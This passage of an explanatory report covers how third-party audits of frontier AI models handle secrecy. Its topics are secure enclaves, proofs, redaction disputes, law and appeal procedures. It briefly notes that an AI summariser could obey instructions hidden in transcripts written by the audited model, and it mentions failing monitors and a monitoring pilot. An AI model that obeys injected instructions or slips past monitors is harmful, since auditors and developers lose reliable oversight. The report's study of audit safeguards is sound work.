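| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word. Running the model in the enclave cost roughly twice as much as running it on an ordinary processor without one, and about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for the processor without an enclave, compared with the graphics chip. The lower accuracy comes mainly from compressing the model. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times.

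Even the slow version is affordable for a small audit. If a model answers 100 questions with 1,000 tokens each, the prototype would take about 15 hours and cost less than $6. The larger problem is that the prototype can't hold a leading model. An auditor who tests a compressed copy instead has to show that compression didn't change the model's dangerous abilities, because losing seven points of accuracy could easily turn a rejection into a pass.

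All of this relies on the chip being secure. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on secure hardware, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. They suggest that parties could run an audit on several makers' chips and choose which to trust. That makes a result harder to forge but a leak more likely, because an attacker needs to break only one chip to get the questions. The risk may be acceptable for a hidden test that the auditor can replace, but probably not for classified weapons knowledge.

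### Zero-knowledge proofs and AI-written summaries

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. A developer would publish a fingerprint of its model, then run the model on a question and produce both the answer and a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave it. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights, and neither side would have to trust a chip maker.

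But whoever runs the model has to know the question, so the proof hides the developer's secrets and not the auditor's. Schnabl and colleagues say that this approach is also orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

Auditors could use the same technique for grading, which takes much less computation. The auditor would publish fingerprints of the answer key and the model's answers, then prove that the announced score follows from them under the agreed rule. The developer could verify that the score was calculated correctly without seeing any questions. This would be practical for multiple-choice tests. If a language model did the grading, the proof would have to cover that model's calculations, which would again take much more computation.

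Some findings can't be reduced to a score. A developer may need to know why its safeguard failed, but the transcripts that show why may be too dangerous for anyone to take away. An AI model inside an enclave could read the transcripts and write a summary for the developer. Both sides would approve the model and its instructions in advance, and the enclave would afterwards delete the transcripts or encrypt them so that only a representative could read them.

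The summary could still leak information. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-word summary could hold about 1,200 bits, six times as much as the answer key of the 100-question test. The summarising model might mistakenly include something it should have left out. It might also follow instructions hidden in the transcripts, a particular risk here because the audited model wrote half of them.

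A form with fixed answers is safer. Ten yes-or-no fields, such as whether most failures involved one topic or whether the model ever refused, can reveal at most ten bits. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* shows that limiting the number of bits an analyst learns also limits overfitting, which supports using such forms for hidden tests. That result does not extend to dangerous knowledge, where ten bits may be enough to identify which of a thousand candidate steps works.

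Apollo Research has proposed another kind of limit for evaluators who inspect models during training. According to MINT Research, the evaluators would work on machines the developer controls, with a cap on how quickly data can leave. The cap would stop them from copying thousands of transcripts, but not from remembering a single sentence.

### A correct run of a faulty test

These tools prove that a particular program ran on a particular model and produced a particular score, but not that the questions were sound. Before Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, an enclave would have correctly certified that every affected score came from running the benchmark on the stated model.

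Secure hardware may even make a faulty test question less likely to be caught. When an auditor tests a model through the developer's ordinary service, an engineer might notice an absurd question in the logs. In an enclave, nobody at the company can see the question, so only the auditor's own staff can catch the mistake. The signed record would settle a dispute over the model version or settings, but it wouldn't help a developer that suspects the answer key is wrong. If no independent expert has read the questions, an auditor with a small budget should pay for that review before paying for an enclave.

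## Who decides what is withheld, and who hears the dispute

The auditor and the developer may disagree about what an enclave should release or what a summary should leave out. In 2026, developers had a large say in what the public could read about an audit, while auditors generally controlled their own hidden tests. Several groups have proposed ways to settle disagreements, but voluntary audits still rely mostly on negotiation.

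### Four possible deciders

The developer, the auditor, a government or a neutral panel could decide what to withhold. Each knows different things and has different reasons to prefer secrecy.

| Decider | What it knows best | What it may gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which details are trade secrets, and whether it has fixed a flaw | Fewer embarrassing findings |
| Auditor | The evidence, and how far each part supports the verdict | Tests that last longer, less scrutiny of its mistakes, and good relations with the developer |
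| Government | Classified intelligence, including what some attackers already know | Less political trouble |
| Neutral panel | Very little at first, though it can question everyone | Less risk of blame after an attack |

A developer may be the only party that can tell when a harmless-looking sentence reveals a training method. It also has a lot of money at stake, because a bad audit could put off investors. Reuters notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share offerings.

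The auditor can best judge whether a cut removes something essential, but it may want to hide a weak test or stay on good terms with the developer, which controls its access. Governments have intelligence that the auditor and developer lack, but officials may also withhold findings for reasons unrelated to security. A US institute never published its October 2024 red-teaming exercise, reportedly for political reasons.

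A panel has no product to sell, but it would probably err towards secrecy. People can find out who approved the release of a paragraph that helps an attacker, but they probably won't notice if the panel withholds one that would have exposed a faulty audit.

It therefore makes sense to split the decision about what to withhold. The developer can identify its trade secrets, the auditor can say whether removing a passage affects the conclusions, and government or outside experts can estimate how much the passage would help an attacker. A panel is most useful when these judgments conflict.

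### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI publicly endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

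Anthropic said that in its current talks, evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. This is partly justified, because a newcomer may not realise that a passing detail about a training run would be valuable to a rival. But newcomers are also least able to resist a change they disagree with. A fixed end date would make the arrangement easier to defend.

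OpenAI denies that it wants to approve whole reports, but it redacts confidential information as standard practice. Its denial matters less if it also decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly include such clauses, but one that defines "confidential" broadly enough works much like a right to approve the report.

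The companies' main argument is that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. This worry is reasonable, since skilled evaluators are scarce and the same organisations often test several companies' models. According to one of Reuters' sources, the parties were discussing whether company employees should observe the evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests further protections, such as limits on taking copies offsite and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join the developer or a competitor.

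None of these measures requires control over a report's text. An evaluator who wanted to pass a training method to a rival could do so in conversation, so editing the public report wouldn't prevent it. A report could still reveal a secret, for example by explaining that a monitor fails because of the way the company trained it. That would justify cutting the explanation, but not the fact that the monitor fails.

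Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". This is the incentive Bak-Coleman describes, and a company can benefit from it without threatening anyone.

President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September, and Trump has called it "morally binding". The one-page document lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but doesn't specify how to conduct it, so it leaves open who decides what is withheld and who hears disputes.

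Companies and evaluators were still negotiating their own terms in October. Anthropic had named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

### Materiality statements in practice

METR and Redwood were able to say more about redactions in their report on the Hugging Face break-in than in their later summary of the OpenAI monitoring pilot. According to Reuters, OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. The evaluators said they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI ultimately gave them. But they said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents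 had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

This was unusually candid, and it shows how much a materiality statement can miss. If the evaluators changed the emphasis by moving their most worrying finding from the first page to an appendix, they could still truthfully say that they had removed nothing important.

Critics objected to calling the report independent because OpenAI could redact passages it disliked and could decline to invite the evaluators back. They also thought the investigation's scope was too narrow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the evaluators couldn't query the main model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. A materiality statement covers only information the evaluators had and then left out. Readers who learn that the redactions were unimportant may wrongly assume that the evaluators saw everything important.

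METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a different arrangement, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The review had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could redact or anonymise the rest.
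4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. This was a notice, not a request for approval, though METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

METR considers the lack of a company veto a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. However, a company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of non-public information, so readers can't rule out that another company joined and then left. This option also gave the companies some leverage, because METR knew that a company that disliked its private report could drop out.

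METR acknowledges that the need for good relationships affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

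The published report includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it describes as subjective. It says the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. These removals did not require METR to qualify the statement.

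This threshold allows redactions that leave the evaluator's conclusion unchanged, even if an outsider could no longer check it. Ten redactions might each leave METR's opinion unchanged but together remove most of the evidence a reader would need. Apollo's terms with OpenAI handle this better because they also cover readers' ability to assess the conclusions. Evaluators could also publish the number of redactions and a general reason for each. A reader would learn more from "fourteen redactions, nine for trade secrets and five for security" than from a statement that nothing important is missing, and an attacker would learn almost nothing.

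### What the law provides

The EU's AI Act gives companies fairly clear rights to be given reasons for certification decisions against them and to appeal, but these rights don't cover private evaluators that companies hire voluntarily. Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body that refuses a certificate must give the applicant detailed reasons. Article 44 requires the body to give reasons if it later suspends or withdraws a certificate, and requires an appeal procedure against its decisions.

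Article 78 requires notified bodies and public authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests, among other things. This mainly stops a notified body from revealing a company's secrets to others. The Act doesn't expressly cover what the body should do if the detailed reasons it owes the company are too dangerous to share.

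Providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, deal with the European Commission instead. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, so the Commission must state the exact grounds for any measure against the provider and explain how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, it must first give the provider at least ten working days to respond.

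Before the Commission fines a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The EU's charter of rights also gives people and companies a right to see their own files when an EU institution deals with them, subject to legitimate interests in confidentiality and business secrecy.

A provider would therefore probably get at least a gist of the findings. If the Commission acted because a filter had failed, the exact grounds should let the provider's engineers identify the filter. But the confidentiality exception could still allow the Commission to withhold hidden test questions or an expert's notes on a pathogen, and the provider might have to ask a court whether the Commission had withheld too much.

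American state laws mostly concern what a developer may hide from the public. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety documents, but lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts must describe the character of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

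Readers need both the developer's explanation of why it cut something, which SB 53 requires, and a materiality statement, in which the auditor says whether the cut matters. SB 53 doesn't require developers to pass an outside audit, so it doesn't need a way to appeal one.

New York's RAISE Act also lets the developer decide what to redact from its safety documents before publishing them. Permitted grounds include trade secrets and public safety. Lawmakers amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Both laws concern the developer's own documents, not evidence that an outside auditor withholds from the developer.

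*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an annual audit and to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Neither requirement gives the developer a right to see the auditor's evidence or to appeal an adverse result. Since the developer hires the auditor, it could try to negotiate those rights in the contract, and the auditor could negotiate limits on them.

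As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. A developer refused certification could have gone without that defence, so access to the reasons for the refusal would have mattered more. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. That might help a developer whose auditor lied, but it wouldn't cover an honest mistake in an answer key, which isn't misconduct.

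### One disputed redaction

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 40 hidden laboratory tasks and rejects any model that gives dangerous help on more than 20. This model does so on 23. The auditor tells the developer the score, the settings and the scoring rule, but withholds four pages of notes in which its virologist explains why each of the 23 answers would help an attacker. The developer suspects that some of the answers only repeat standard textbooks. If the auditor reclassified three of them as harmless, the model would pass.

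The dispute would probably begin with comments on a draft. Brundage and colleagues would let the company respond at set points in the audit to correct factual errors, add context and answer preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document the responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final audit record, so readers could see the objections and how the auditor dealt with them.

In this case, the developer could ask the auditor to compare all 23 answers with standard textbooks, which the auditor could do without showing anyone the notes. If the auditor found three harmless answers, the developer would win the dispute without seeing the four pages. If the auditor refused to check, a regulator or the company's board could read the refusal in the record.

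If the developer doesn't believe the auditor's answer, the auditor would have to justify withholding the notes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that a review committee complete and sign a five-part justification for every restriction on hazardous research material. A justification for the four pages might look like this.

| What the justification must cover | What the committee might write |
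|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale | A trained biologist whose experiments keep failing could use the notes to find out why |
| How plausible and how serious the harm is | Few people have the skills, but one success could start an outbreak |
| Whether a milder measure would work | The auditor could replace each explanation with a label, either "textbook" or "specialist" |
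| The level of disclosure | A vetted outside expert may read the notes, but the developer's staff may not |
| When to reconsider | In six months, or when a journal publishes the same information |

The third part would probably be the most useful here. An auditor who thinks only about whether to hand over the four pages may overlook the labels, which would show the developer how many answers came from textbooks without explaining any of them. The labels would reveal a little, because the developer would learn that the other answers contained specialist knowledge.

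Navaie offers four levels of disclosure: public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted third parties, and delayed release. The committee has a reason to refuse a restriction if any part of its justification is missing. A public log records the restriction, the categories of withheld material, the disclosure level, the review date, and the names of the committee members who signed. Anyone can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee lacked independence, or that the restriction has continued past its review date. A second committee then reviews the restriction, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the original decision.

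Navaie designed this procedure for research papers, and an audit would need some changes. The minimum committee includes the study's principal investigator, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. In an audit, the lead auditor would take the investigator's place and vote on whether to withhold their own evidence. The appeal committee could also include several people who had already approved the restriction, and replacing them all would be fairer in an audit. Signing by name encourages care, but a public list of people who have read dangerous virology notes could attract criminals, so some names in the log might have to be kept from the public.

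*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier work by Sven Cattell and colleagues to propose an outside panel for a related problem, in which a developer disputes a report that its model behaves dangerously. The reporter may have picked a biased sample, such as 20 bad answers among thousands of harmless ones, and the developer may have data that shows this but can't safely show it to the reporter. The panel can ask for the data. The panel and the developer then decide together whether the data is too sensitive for the reporter to see, and what to do next.

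In the virology case, the auditor has the secret evidence and the developer is the outsider. If the panel followed the same rule, it would decide jointly with the auditor whether the developer could see the notes, which would give the auditor half the decision about its own secrecy. It would be fairer for the auditor to explain the danger and leave the decision to the panel. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want the panel to be neutral or to represent major vendors and reporters well. Including other AI developers would be a poor choice here, because rivals would see both the notes and the model's weaknesses.

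Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for unresolved disagreements, including those about redactions, until a standard-setting body exists to handle them. Arbitration is practical because a contract can provide for it without any new law. The contract would have to settle who arbitrates and how dangerous a passage must be before the auditor can withhold it, since the proposal specifies neither. An arbitrator with no knowledge of virology would probably defer to the auditor, so the parties would need someone with access to an independent expert. They could use the team of lawyers and scientists that might serve as cleared representatives, as long as nobody both represents the developer and decides the case.

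Even if the arbitrator agrees that the notes should stay secret, the developer may think the verdict is wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides for an appeal against the verdict itself. In these audits, outsiders ask an AI company's staff to explain, without using AI, research that AI may have largely produced. If the staff can't, the company must pause releases that depend on the work until they learn enough.

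The staff first receive a draft report and have a set time to request corrections. They or their managers can then appeal to an audit review board, which may be a regulator, an accrediting body or, for an internal audit, an oversight team within the company. The board examines the records of the audit and usually meets both sides. It may also appoint a second team, though the paper recommends that it rely mainly on the original meeting so that staff don't have more time to prepare.

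In the virology case, a board with a biological expert could read the notes, examine the 23 answers and correct the score without showing the developer anything secret. The board would have less reason to avoid a second test if the developer had to submit the same version of the model, because the developer could not then train the model for the test. An attested fingerprint could confirm that the version was the same.

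Bodkin and colleagues would keep any restrictions in force during an appeal. If the auditor's rejection had blocked the model's release, the model would stay unreleased while the board considered the case. This is sensible for a serious biological risk, because the model can still be released later if the appeal succeeds. The four pages should also stay secret during the appeal, since the developer's staff couldn't unlearn what they had read.

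Both rules favour the auditor, which then has little reason to hurry. The board could set a deadline, perhaps starting from the EU's minimum of ten working days. But if the rejection lapsed automatically when the auditor missed the deadline, the public would bear the risk of the auditor's delay. Penalising the auditor or letting another team take over would be safer.

The procedures cover different parts of the dispute, as the table shows.

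| Procedure | Question it would settle in this case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structured comments, from Brundage and colleagues | Has the auditor overlooked a fact the developer knows? | The auditor can reject the comment |
| Signed justification, from Navaie | Is there a good enough reason to withhold the notes? | The lead auditor would sit on the committee |
| Adjunct panel, from Sidhpurwala and colleagues | Are the notes too sensitive for the developer? | The party with the secret shares the decision |
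| Arbitration, from Brundage and colleagues | Who is right about the redaction? | The contract has to supply the arbitrator and the test |
| Appeal board, from Bodkin and colleagues | Is the rejection itself correct? | The board may belong to the company in an internal audit |

An auditor could take comments first, then write a justification only for the passages still in dispute. One outside body could then hear both the argument about secrecy and the appeal against the verdict, since both require reading the same notes. It should decide the two questions separately, because a virologist's notes on a model's answers may be too dangerous to share and still be wrong about some of those answers.

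### Checking the deciders

An outside body can also make mistakes or become too friendly with one side. Brundage and colleagues want governments to authorise an independent nonprofit that would oversee AI auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would set standards, inspect auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. To keep one government from dominating it, the paper suggests letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. The nonprofit should also have diverse funding and substantial board representation from outside the AI and auditing industries.

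Such a body could repeat some audits with the same access as the original auditor and inspect a random sample of redactions. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits would be needed to find at least one failure, and the same arithmetic applies to redactions. If a share f of an auditor's redactions are unjustified, a random sample of n redactions will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 10% are unjustified, the body needs to inspect 22 redactions for a 90% chance of finding one, and 44 for a 99% chance. If 5% are unjustified, it needs to inspect 45 and 90 respectively.

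These figures assume that the inspector recognises every bad redaction and that mistakes are independent. A typical report may have too few redactions for a useful sample, so the inspector would have to pool them across several audits. The inspector would also need the unredacted text. California's rule that developers keep it for five years would be a useful model for auditors, although a store of dangerous findings from many companies would need very good security.

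Auditors also need some protection from the companies whose systems they reject. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer might sue over an honest audit that hurt its sales or share price, and that auditors may decline to examine the riskiest systems because they have much less money than the developers. The researchers recommend a legal safe harbour for auditors who follow established good practice, though not blanket immunity. Lawmakers could make that protection depend on the auditor giving signed reasons for what it withholds and accepting an outside review. A careful auditor could then reject a model without risking bankruptcy, and the developer could still take its complaint to the outside reviewer.
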